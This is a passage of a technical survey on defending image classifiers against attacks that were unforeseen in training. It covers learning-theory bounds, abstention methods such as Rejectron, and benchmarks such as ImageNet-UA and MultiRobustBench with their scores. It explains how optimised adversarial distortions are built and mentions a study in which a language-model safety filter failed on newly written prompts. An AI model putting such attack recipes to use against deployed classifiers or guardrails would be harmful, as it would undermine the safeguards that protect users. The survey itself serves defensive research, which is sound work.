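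Real attackers can take the oracle's place if the defender sees each successful attack and learns the correct label. The number of successful attacks is then at most the Littlestone dimension, even if the attackers invent new methods. This guarantee is more useful for a spam filter than for the lock on a stolen phone, which an attacker needs to open only once. The limit is also very loose for neural networks. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, and a network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so this calculation guarantees only that attackers will succeed no more than 32 million times.

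The guarantees for imperfect programs and live attackers also require realizability, meaning that some classifier in the class is right on every input the attacker may submit. Nobody has found such a classifier even for CIFAR-10 under the standard L∞ budget, where the leading model is wrong a quarter of the time. With a perfect oracle, the learner does not need realizability, but the guarantees are weaker without it. If the best classifier in the class errs on 25% of attacked inputs, the simpler of two methods guarantees only that the error is at most about 50%. The other gets close to 25%, but the bound on its number of queries grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

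#### Partial knowledge of the attack

Defenders often know something about the attack, such as its general form but not its size. Lechner and colleagues study the case where the true perturbation set belongs to a known collection. If the sets are nested, like L2 balls of increasing radius, the learner needs no oracle. It takes some training examples, finds the largest radius at which a classifier in the class makes no mistakes on them, and keeps that classifier. A classifier that withstands a larger radius than the true one also withstands the true one. A single classifier chosen this way may still do badly when attackers alter new inputs, so the proof adapts an earlier method that trains classifiers on small samples of the data and combines them by majority vote. A finite VC dimension is then enough, so the method works for thresholds on a continuous line, where the method for wholly unknown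 sets fails.

This result depends on realizability. Lechner and colleagues give a nested collection that no learner can handle from examples alone without that assumption. The number of examples is another obstacle, since the bound grows in proportion to d·2^d for a class of VC dimension d, a factor of about 21 million at d = 20.

If the defender knows neither the radius nor the norm, the collection might contain balls of every radius in each of four norms. These balls are no longer all nested, so the same data can require different classifiers for different attackers, as in the number line example. In that case, the learner needs an attack oracle or the option to abstain.

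### How far an attack moves the model's features

A defender without an oracle can train against one attack and hope that the robustness carries over to others. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) studies how much worse a model can do when it is trained against an attack with perturbation set S but the real attacker has a larger set T that contains S.

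Dai and colleagues split the model f into two parts. The feature extractor h turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the top part g turns these features into scores for the classes. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

To calculate it, take each input x, find the two allowed versions whose features are farthest apart, measure the distance between those features, and average the result over the data. The bound is

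L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where L_S and L_T are the average losses under the worst change in S and in T. The number σ limits how much g can stretch the distance between two sets of features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change for each unit of change in the scores.

For each input, the proof compares the worst version in S with the worst version in T. Both belong to T, so their features are no farther apart than the maximum in the definition of V. The top part can stretch this distance by a factor of at most σ, and the loss can differ by at most ρ times the stretched distance. Averaging over the data gives the bound. For example, if σ = 2, ρ = 1 and V(h, T) = 0.1, a model with a loss of 0.5 on the training attack has a loss of at most 0.7 on the unforeseen one.

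V(h, T) depends on T, which the defender doesn't know. Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function s, an increasing function that falls to zero as its input does and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h in the class. If such a function exists, the defender can reduce the bound for T by reducing the variation over S, without knowing T.

An expansion function provably exists when the features are a linear function of the input, the ratio of that linear function's greatest stretch to its least has a fixed limit, and T adds another p-norm ball to S. If such a linear function hardly moves the features anywhere in a small ball, it can't stretch any direction much, so a larger ball won't move them far either. But no expansion function exists in general when S contains only the original input, because every feature extractor then has zero variation over S,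 whatever its variation over T.

The expansion function is the crucial assumption, and nobody can check it for a neural network facing a distortion that wasn't specified in advance. A network's features may hardly change near the training images but change sharply farther away. Dai and colleagues plot the relation between the two variations for a network on CIFAR-10. The plot is evidence about the attacks they chose, but it doesn't prove that the relation holds for others.

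The basic bound is more useful once an attack is known, because the defender can then estimate V(h, T) without retraining the model. But a gradient-based search may miss the two versions that are farthest apart, which would make the estimated limit too low. Low variation alone also doesn't make a model good, since features that never change have zero variation but can't distinguish classes. Any training method that penalises variation, such as Dai and colleagues', therefore has to balance low variation against accuracy.

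### Letting the model abstain

A model that may abstain can handle both attackers on the number line by answering 1 below −2.5, answering 0 above 2.5, and abstaining in between. It gets both genuine inputs right and never gives a wrong answer to an altered one. Under Lechner and colleagues' scoring rule, abstaining counts as an error on a genuine input but not on an altered one. If abstaining never counted as an error, a model that always abstained would have a perfect score.

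They also give a general method that answers only when all classifiers in the class that fit the training data agree. Under realizability, one of these classifiers is right on every input the attacker may submit, so a unanimous answer is always correct. The method therefore works against every perturbation set, without an oracle or a list of attacks. Its drawback is that it can also abstain on genuine inputs. It does so less often as the data grow if the class has a finite disagreement coefficient, which roughly means that classifiers close to the true rule disagree only in a small region.

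Some simple classes lack this property. Suppose the true rule assigns 1 to the numbers inside some interval and 0 to all others, and every training example has label 0. A short interval could lie in any gap between the examples, so the classifiers that fit the data never agree on a new input, and the model always abstains.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) handles unspecified attacks by giving the learner the unlabelled test inputs as well as the training data. The attacker may submit any inputs and may know the training data, the true rule, the trained model and the algorithm. Seeing the test inputs together helps the learner detect an attacker who finds one mistake and repeats it. A hundred test inputs crowded into a gap between training examples are suspicious, even if each looks ordinary alone. In an experiment on handwritten letters, the attacker found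 one misclassified example of each letter and submitted 3,000 almost identical copies. An existing abstention method that did not use the test inputs failed on all these attacks.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for a class C and a tolerance ε:

1. Train a classifier h in C on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
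3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and use h to answer the remaining inputs.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining test inputs. If h were wrong on more, the algorithm would have continued, because the true rule belongs to C and agrees with h on the training examples, which makes it a candidate in step 2. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and a fairly simple rule that accepts all n of them is unlikely to reject many genuine test inputs, which come from the same source.

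For a class of VC dimension d, let there be n training examples and n genuine test inputs, of which the attacker may replace any number. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of submitted inputs that the model gets wrong and the share of genuine inputs that it would reject are both at most

ε* = √( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

The error on future inputs from a fixed but arbitrary test source Q is at most 2ε*, and the rejection rate on the training source P is at most ε*. Here ε* has a larger value, √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

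With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the first formula gives about 5.9% and the second about 9.9%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, because the sum of the two rates must be at least a constant times √(d/n) for some classes. Halving these bounds therefore takes about four times as much data.

The error limit applies to the whole batch, so it offers weak protection against an attacker who submits only a small share of the inputs. A 5.9% limit on 100,000 inputs allows up to about 5,900 wrong answers. A pirate who hides 1,000 altered films among 99,000 legitimate uploads could get them all through without violating the guarantee.

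The model can reject any number of altered inputs. If attackers alter 30% of a batch, the model may reject that 30% and up to another ε* of the batch. This is the intended behaviour, but somebody has to review the rejected inputs, and attackers could submit enough altered inputs to overwhelm the reviewers.

This result depends on two assumptions, abstention and access to the test inputs, and some deployed systems can meet both. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector once a day and sending the rejected images for inspection, but a driverless car can't wait to collect a batch of inputs before acting. Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against using the method when the training data underrepresent a group of people, since that group could receive most of the rejections.

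The assumption that the true rule belongs to C is harder to meet. If the best classifier in C still errs on a share η of both training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% at η = 1%. A richer class reduces η but increases the VC dimension d. If d is one million, which is modest for a modern network, the first formula falls to 10% only with nearly seven billion training examples and as many test inputs. With less data, a very flexible network could agree with h on every training example and disagree with it on every test input, and Rejectron would then reject the whole batch. The theorem doesn't cover the simpler program used in the experiment on letters, which learned to tell training inputs from test inputs and worked well there.

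#### Later work on abstention

Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the classifier in C with the fewest errors on any labelled data, and this subroutine can take too long to run. For classes such as halfspaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms whose running time stays manageable as the number of input values grows. A newer method, from *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), fits a polynomial to the labelled data and then filters the test inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that learn to copy an expert's actions, which hand control back to the expert instead of rejecting an input.

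*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) removes the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an attacker may insert any number of them among the genuine ones. The learner is not penalized for abstaining on an inserted input. A learner that knows the distribution of genuine inputs can succeed with any class of finite VC dimension. When the distribution is unknown, the paper covers only a few simple classes, and a later thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), corrects parts of its argument.

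Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, extend the result for unknown distributions to every class of finite VC dimension. They show that errors as a share of inputs approach zero as the stream grows. But their general proof requires the attacker to choose all the insertions in advance. For an attacker who responds to the model's answers, they prove the result only for certain structured classes, including linear classifiers. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) adds a lower bound on the trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for classes of any VC dimension.

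These sequential methods learn from the correct labels of earlier inputs, including inputs the attacker inserted. A video site gets such labels only for uploads that its reviewers check or film owners report, so it would record unnoticed pirated copies as legitimate uploads.

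## Benchmark tests against attacks absent from training

The guarantees described so far depend on conditions that rarely hold for image classifiers, such as a perfect attack oracle or a known class that contains the true rule. A benchmark doesn't need these conditions, but it gives no guarantee. Its builders write a set of attacks, ask defenders not to train on them, and measure each model's accuracy under every attack. As Gilmer and colleagues had warned, random distortions usually do less damage than chosen ones, so the main benchmarks search for the distortion that harms each model most.

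ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of this kind for photographs, has two versions with different attacks and scores. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and its 2020 revision added the name ImageNet-UA and a summary score called mUAR. In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title, with more attacks and a new score called UA2.

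### How an attack draws wood grain or snow

Each attack in the 2023 version is a small drawing program A. It takes a picture x and a list of hidden numbers δ, and returns an altered picture:

x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The budget ε limits the hidden numbers, not the pixels, so a small budget can still produce a change that anyone would see.

The Wood attack lays a pattern of rings over the picture, like those in a sawn log. For a pixel at position (u, v), the pattern's value is sin(√(u² + v²)), so pixels at the same distance from the centre get the same value. The hidden numbers alter the inputs to this formula, so changing them distorts the rings.

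The attacker searches for harmful hidden numbers with projected gradient descent (PGD), changing the settings of a drawing instead of pixels. At the benchmark's standard strength, each hidden number has a budget of 0.05 and moves by 0.005 in each of 80 steps, and the program redraws the rings after every step. PGD can be used here because the drawing program is differentiable, so a small change in a hidden number makes a small change in the picture that the attacker can calculate exactly.

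The Snow attack begins with a grid of numbers, nearly all zero. A filter turns each nonzero number into a snowflake, and the attack adjusts the flakes' intensity. In the earlier version, Kang and colleagues found that heavy random snowfall hardly affected classifiers, while lighter snow optimised by the attack caused confident mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues compared the gradient method with a random search that tried 1,000 settings for each picture. Accuracy was 74.1% under random search and 7.2% under the gradient method.

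### Scores relative to a defender who knew the attack

Some attacks are hard to withstand even for a defender who has trained on them. The earlier version of ImageNet-UA allows for this by comparing each model with one that trained on the attack in question. The score for a single attack A is its UAR:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six sizes of A) / (sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against A achieves at those sizes)

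The Elastic attack warps the picture. Networks trained on it reach 85.9% accuracy at the smallest distortion size and 22.5% at the largest, with an average of 67.1%. A model that averages 30% against Elastic scores 100 × 30/67.1, or about 45. The trained networks average 74.9% against Fog, so the same 30% scores only 40. OpenAI explained when it announced the method in August 2019 that a score near 100 means a model does about as well as one built with knowledge of the attack.

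The formula uses six sizes because too narrow a range can reverse the conclusion. One network trained on L2 attacks seemed robust to slight warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

The summary score, mUAR, is the average UAR over six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The JPEG attack changes the frequency values that JPEG files use to store a picture, and Gabor covers the picture with patterned noise. The average excludes L∞ and L2, which defenders usually train on.

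Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on a 100-class part of ImageNet, each against one of the eight attacks. All had the same common design, ResNet-50. Those that trained on L∞ attacks gave these results:

| L∞ budget in training (in steps of 1/255) | Accuracy without attack | Score against L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
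| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A modest amount of L∞ training helps against attacks absent from training. Raising the budget from 4 to 32 then increases the L∞ score from 72.1 to 88.1 but reduces mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8. Even the score against L2, the most closely related attack, falls from 73.6 to 41.9. A developer who looked only at the L∞ column would choose one of the two bottom rows and get a network that is weaker against everything else.

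Lower ordinary accuracy could explain part of the fall in mUAR, since a network that misclassifies more clean pictures also misclassifies more attacked ones. But it can't be the main reason, because the network with the largest L2 budget had even lower ordinary accuracy, 68.3%, and yet its mUAR was 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy L∞ training fits the network to L∞ distortions and makes it less robust to others.

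L2 training gave the best result of any training against a single attack, an mUAR of 50.7. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice as much computation and reached 50.9. Networks trained on the same attack they were tested against scored above 80, and often above 90. The difference of thirty points or more roughly measures how much robustness a defender loses by not knowing the attack. More data did little to close this gap. A larger network trained on about a billion images scored 19.0, compared with 13.4 for the same design without them.

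### The 2023 version and its baseline results

The newer ImageNet-UA has nineteen attacks, none of them an Lp attack on the pixels. Eight form the core: Wood, Snow, JPEG, Gabor, Elastic, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Glitch greys the picture and shifts its colours within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons, and Pixel makes parts of the picture blocky. UA2 is the plain average of a model's accuracy under these eight attacks:

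UA2 = (1/8) × (sum of the model's accuracies under the eight core attacks)

UA2 can't be compared with mUAR. A standard ResNet-50 has an mUAR of 14.0 and a UA2 of 1.6%, but UA2 uses all thousand ImageNet classes, a different mix of attacks and no normalisation. The earlier attacks, used for mUAR, also had to produce a particular wrong answer, chosen at random, while any wrong answer counted for the 2023 attacks used for UA2.

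The attacker has white-box access, and defenders may not hide their gradients or train on the core attacks. Each attack comes in three strengths. The main results use the middle strength, at which human viewers in a test still recognised most of the pictures. In the table below, the L∞ column shows accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255, and the last column names the core attack that lowered accuracy the most.

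| Model | Accuracy without attack | L∞ | UA2 | Lowest accuracy under a core attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, standard training with extra data | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
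| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |

ConvNeXt and ViT are newer network designs. DINOv2, a large model from Meta trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the highest UA2 in the study. ConvNeXt-V2-large also beat both adversarially trained ResNets on UA2, although its accuracy under the L∞ attack was zero. UA2 rose with model size in the ConvNeXt-V2 family, from 9.8% with 29 million weights to 14.9% with 89 million and 19.1% with 198 million. Ordinary progress in computer vision therefore brought some robustness to visible distortions but none to small L∞ changes. Specialised defences raised UA2 further, mostly in tests on smaller datasets.

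Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L∞ training as a baseline because it raised the ResNet-50's score to 13.9%, compared with 10.0% for L∞ training. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, under which the L2-trained network scores 39.7% and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. L2 training also led in the 2020 study, but JPEG was one of the six attacks there too. With a different attack in place of JPEG, the 2023 recommendation might well have favored L∞ training.

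#### Whether DINOv2's lead is real

DINOv2's accuracy under PGD hardly changes with the perturbation budget, falling from 16.7% at 2/255 to 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. An attacker with four times the budget should do much more damage, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range. DINOv2's nearly flat accuracy suggests that PGD's search for a damaging perturbation gets stuck.

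Kaufmann and colleagues checked this with stronger versions of PGD from AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard. DINOv2's accuracy dropped to 0.0% at all three budgets. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell only a few points, from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255.

The core attacks also use ordinary PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high for the same reason. The AutoAttack check covered only the L∞ attack, so the size of any overestimate is unknown. There is therefore little reason to trust DINOv2's 1.9-point lead over the adversarially trained ViT.

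The UA2 scores probably understate a model's robustness to attackers who can't read its weights. In a test on 1,000 pictures, the core attacks cut a small ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 82.1% to about 12% when they used its gradients. Accuracy was about 68% when the distortions were optimised on a ResNet-50 instead, and about 75% when their settings were chosen at random. An attacker who optimises a distortion on a different model may therefore do only a little better than one who picks it at random, though an attacker who can submit many queries should do better.

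### Average against worst-case scoring

The L∞-trained ResNet-50 scored as follows on the eight core attacks:

| Wood | Snow | Glitch | Elastic | JPEG | Pixel | Gabor | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9% | 15.6% | 14.4% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The average is 10.0%. An attacker who knows this table will use Kaleidoscope every time, and the network will then be right on seven pictures in a thousand instead of a hundred. The attacker can do better still by choosing the attack separately for each picture. If Wood fools the network on one half of the pictures and Snow on the other half, its accuracy is 50% under each attack but zero against someone who may use either. In general,

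accuracy when the attacker chooses for each picture ≤ accuracy under the worst single attack ≤ average accuracy

For this network the first quantity is at most 0.7%. For DINOv2 it is at most 14.2%, and could be far lower.

Average accuracy is the right measure when attackers don't respond to the model. If uploaders distort pictures with whatever software they own, for example, the expected accuracy is an average weighted by how often each distortion occurs. UA2 gives each attack a weight of one eighth, which isn't based on how often real uploaders use it. If nine in ten uploaders used Kaleidoscope and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven attacks, the L∞-trained network's expected accuracy would be 1.8%.

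Attackers would need little skill or knowledge of the model to discover Kaleidoscope, the worst case in the table. With random polygons and no optimisation, it cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.2% to 6.3%, while most of the other unoptimised attacks left it above 50%. The accuracy of a small adversarially trained network of another design fell from 71.1% to 10.2%.

A worst-case score depends on a single attack, so one attack with too high a strength setting can push every model's score close to zero, where a ranking means little. But like robust accuracy under a small perturbation set, a worst-case score is an upper bound on what the model would achieve if the attacker had more options, whereas an average can rise when someone adds an easy attack.

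### Ranking defences across many attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranked 16 defended CIFAR-10 models by both kinds of score. It used nine types of attack at twenty strengths each, 180 combinations in all. The types included three Lp attacks, colour shifts, two ways of moving pixels, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. No model was trained on all 180 combinations, and the model with the best average score was trained on about 9% of them.

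The competitiveness ratio resembles UAR. For each attack, it is the model's accuracy divided by that of a small network, ResNet-18, trained on that attack, times 100. A model with 45% accuracy on an attack where the ResNet-18 reaches 60% scores 75. One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over the 180 attacks, and the other by their lowest.

The best average was 67.76, from a model trained on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30. Since the specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the model with that score was right at most 3.3% of the time under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. A model can do worse than guessing because the attacker steers it away from the correct answer.

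The two leaderboards also rank the defences differently. The top three models on worst-case score came fourth to sixth on average score and had the lowest accuracy on unattacked pictures. As Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer on the visual-similarity attack, the average score generally rose while the worst-case score fell, because the networks became weaker against elastic warping. Extra training data raised the average score but had little effect on the worst-case score. Larger networks scored lower than smaller ones, which the team attributes to overfitting to the attacks in training.

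Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. The best average ratio any model achieved across the twenty strengths of elastic warping was 38.48, and that model ranked only seventh overall. A site operator worried about warped images would do better to choose a model by its elastic warping results than by its overall rank.

MultiRobustBench also reports a stability constant, which is meant to show whether a small change in the attack causes a sudden loss of accuracy. A model that trained on L2 changes up to 0.50 should not collapse at 0.51, for example. The constant takes pairs of attacks of similar difficulty, one known to the defender, and finds the largest value of

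(difference in the model's accuracy) / (difference in the attacks' difficulty)

where difficulty is the specialist's error rate. The idea is sensible but the numbers are hard to use. The leader on average score has a constant of 1,901. Accuracy can differ by at most 100 points, so on this definition the pair of attacks behind that figure differed in difficulty by no more than about 0.05 points, or five of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Retraining the specialist could easily change a gap that small.

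The leaderboard covers only CIFAR-10, because running 180 attacks on larger pictures takes too much computation.

### What a public suite cannot show

Any defender can download a published attack and train on it, so ImageNet-UA relies on defenders choosing not to. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor were already in the 2020 version, so half of the 2023 version's eight core attacks had been public for about three years when Kaufmann and colleagues tested their models. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues used all eight in experiments on how to update a model as its defender learns of new attacks. That use is legitimate, but once a model has trained on Snow, its accuracy on Snow no longer measures robustness to an unforeseen attack.

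Defenders can also overfit to a suite of attacks without training on it. A team that builds twenty models and publishes the one with the highest UA2 has used the core attacks to choose its defence. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside the eleven other attacks for such tuning, but nobody can check from a finished model whether its builders tuned only on those. A test of text filters for language models suggests how large the effect might be. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one filter scored 91% on public prompts and 34% on newly written ones, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

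It is difficult to say which distortions are absent from a large pretrained model's training data. Many millions of photographs will include real snow, blocky low-quality copies and pictures with shapes drawn over them. These images may teach a model something about the distortions that are meant to be new in ImageNet-UA, even though they aren't optimised attacks.

Even if everyone followed the rules, a high score would be limited evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks, because the eight core attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers will do. They all distort a given picture using a program with convenient gradients. None of them crops a film frame, re-films it from a screen or substitutes a different picture with the same content. A low score is more informative because each failure is a working attack on that model, regardless of what other attacks exist.

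Keeping the test attacks secret would keep them unforeseen for longer, but other researchers couldn't check them, and repeated scores would gradually reveal something about them. The plan for MultiRobustBench was to keep adding new attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues instead include time in the test. Their defender starts with some known attacks and learns of others later. For a grace period after each discovery, the model's loss may rise up to a looser limit. After that, its loss on the worst attack known so far for each picture must return below a stricter limit. Such a grace period may be tolerable for a spam filter but not for the lock on a stolen phone.

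### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The ImageNet-UA scores are for models from 2023 and earlier. Newer studies have tested larger models, but with other kinds of attack, so they don't update the UA2 table.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. It covers 36 models, including DINOv2 and several that learned from pictures paired with text, such as CLIP, SigLIP 2 and PaliGemma. The six categories of change include geometric masks over the picture, altered objects, artistic renderings and ordinary corruptions such as noise. The researchers set no limit on the size of a change, and many changes are obvious. They measure the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change.

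The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close, after training on about 155 times as many images. Across all 36 models, the rate fell with the number of training images n roughly as

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀ n

which gives about 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion. On this estimate, multiplying the data by 18,000 removes little more than a third of the failures. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of about 13 points, but models with more data also tended to be larger, so the separate effects are uncertain. The result on size differs from MultiRobustBench's, where larger networks did worse. Those networks had all trained on a few specific attacks, which gave the larger ones something to overfit.

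DINOv2's failure rate is 10.3% in Zimmerli and colleagues' test, but its UA2 of 27.7% means a failure rate above 70%. The main difference is that Zimmerli and colleagues' attacker can't see the model's gradients and doesn't tune each change to the model. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, a standard ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy when the attacks weren't optimised and 1.6% when they were, while an L2 adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 43.2% and 13.9%. The adversarially trained network was better only against optimised attacks, so a test that uses only random distortions can lead a defender who faces a capable attacker to choose the wrong model.

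The same caution applies to *DINOv3* (2025), which presents DINOv2's successor. The new model gained about ten points on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects and thirteen on objects photographed in unusual settings, and it had the best results on random corruptions among the models compared. These tests use unfamiliar pictures but no attacker. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 23 kinds of change, of which twelve are attacks from the Lp family and eleven are ordinary corruptions. None is an optimised visible attack of the kind in ImageNet-UA.

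Models that take both pictures and text can read words in a picture, which exposes them to an attack that the older suites don't test. An attacker can write a misleading word on a picture, and the model may answer with the word instead of the object. This attack is plainly visible and requires no access to the model's weights. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests such models on photographs with real words in the scene, on ImageNet pictures with the wrong label added as text, and on 1,000 animal pictures that contain misleading writing. It covers classification, marking out objects and answering questions about a picture. The test pictures are the same for every model, whereas a real attacker could keep trying other words, sizes and positions until one worked.

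## Experiments with defences against unknown attacks

Few of the models in the benchmark tables came from methods designed to defend against unforeseen attacks. Such methods train the model to withstand a wider range of input changes, clean or reject suspicious inputs before classification, or update the model when a new attack appears. The published scores for these methods warrant caution, because several of the best fell sharply under attacks aimed at the defence itself.

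### Training a fixed model to generalise

The simplest idea is to train on more kinds of attack and hope that the model copes with the rest. For each training picture, a program generates one altered version per attack. Tramèr and Boneh proposed minimising either the mean loss over all these versions (the average objective) or the highest loss among them (the maximum objective). Picking one attack at random for each batch of pictures takes less computation.

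Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using four attacks: L∞, L2, StAdv (which warps a picture by moving its pixels slightly) and ReColor (which shifts its colours).

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Average over the four attacks | Worst attack for each picture | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum objective | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 |
| Average objective | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 |
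| One attack at random | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 |

The averages are almost equal, so a defender who expects a mixture of attacks could save 48 hours by choosing attacks at random. The maximum objective is worth the extra time only against an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each image.

All these networks had been trained on all four attacks, so their scores are little evidence of robustness to unforeseen ones. In a related experiment, the same team took a network trained on L2 attacks and trained it further on L2 and StAdv together. Its accuracy under StAdv rose from 2.1% to 58.7%. Under two attacks it had not been trained on, the results were mixed: accuracy rose from 44.9% to 49.0% under ReColor but fell from 28.4% to 12.5% under L∞. Training on an additional attack can therefore make a model less robust to an unforeseen one.

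The Meta Noise Generator is a more elaborate method, in which a second network learns to produce the training noise that best prepares the classifier for several Lp attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it raised UA2, the average accuracy under eight mostly visible attacks, from 21.4% to 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. The 21.4% baseline is an L2-trained network, however. Their appendix also lists an L∞-trained network at 39.8%, and the gain over that network is only 11.3 points.

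The L2-trained network has a listed budget of 2, four times the usual one, yet it classifies 95.5% of unattacked pictures correctly, almost the same as a network with no adversarial training (95.8%). Another L2-trained network in the same study, with a budget of only 1, gets 82.3%. Training at a budget of 2 should lower accuracy on unattacked pictures at least as much, so either the listed budget or the choice of network is probably a mistake. The network with a budget of 1 has a UA2 of 45.8%, and the generator gains 5.3 points over that baseline.

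Using more training data worked just as well. A network trained on L∞ attacks with 50 million synthetic images reached a UA2 of 51.5%. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 92.4%, compared with 88.9% for the generator.

#### A distance closer to human vision

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept adversarial training but replaced the Lp budget with a distance that follows human judgment more closely. This distance, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures:

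1. Run both pictures through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the values so that their squares add up to one. Then divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
3. Join all the scaled values into one long list, φ(x), and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

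The attacker may now submit any picture x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Ordinary PGD has trouble here because projecting back into such an irregular region is difficult. The team's strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, uses a penalty instead and maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

where L measures how strongly the model prefers a wrong class to the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it, and the attack adjusts λ until it finds a harmful picture within the budget. Perceptual adversarial training runs a faster version of this attack on each batch and trains on the results.

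Laidlaw and colleagues tested a network on 100 ImageNet classes against L∞, L2, JPEG, StAdv and ReColor attacks, none of which it had trained on. When the attacker could choose the most effective of the five for each image, the network classified 32.5% of images correctly, compared with 12.3% for a network trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L∞ attacks.

This is a large improvement, but it isn't clear that the five attacks were unforeseen. In their 2022 paper on variation, Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS attack is stronger than all five and contains a large portion of the changes they can make. By their definition, an attack is foreseen if its perturbation set lies inside the one used in training. The experiment shows that one broad set can cover several narrow ones, but it is weaker evidence about attacks outside the broad set. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately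 left visible changes such as stickers out of their threat model.

Their own attack was also hard to withstand. It cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

ImageNet-UA tests the method on visible changes. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on a hundred ImageNet classes:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 88.7% | 3.2% |
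| L∞ | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| Perceptual with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

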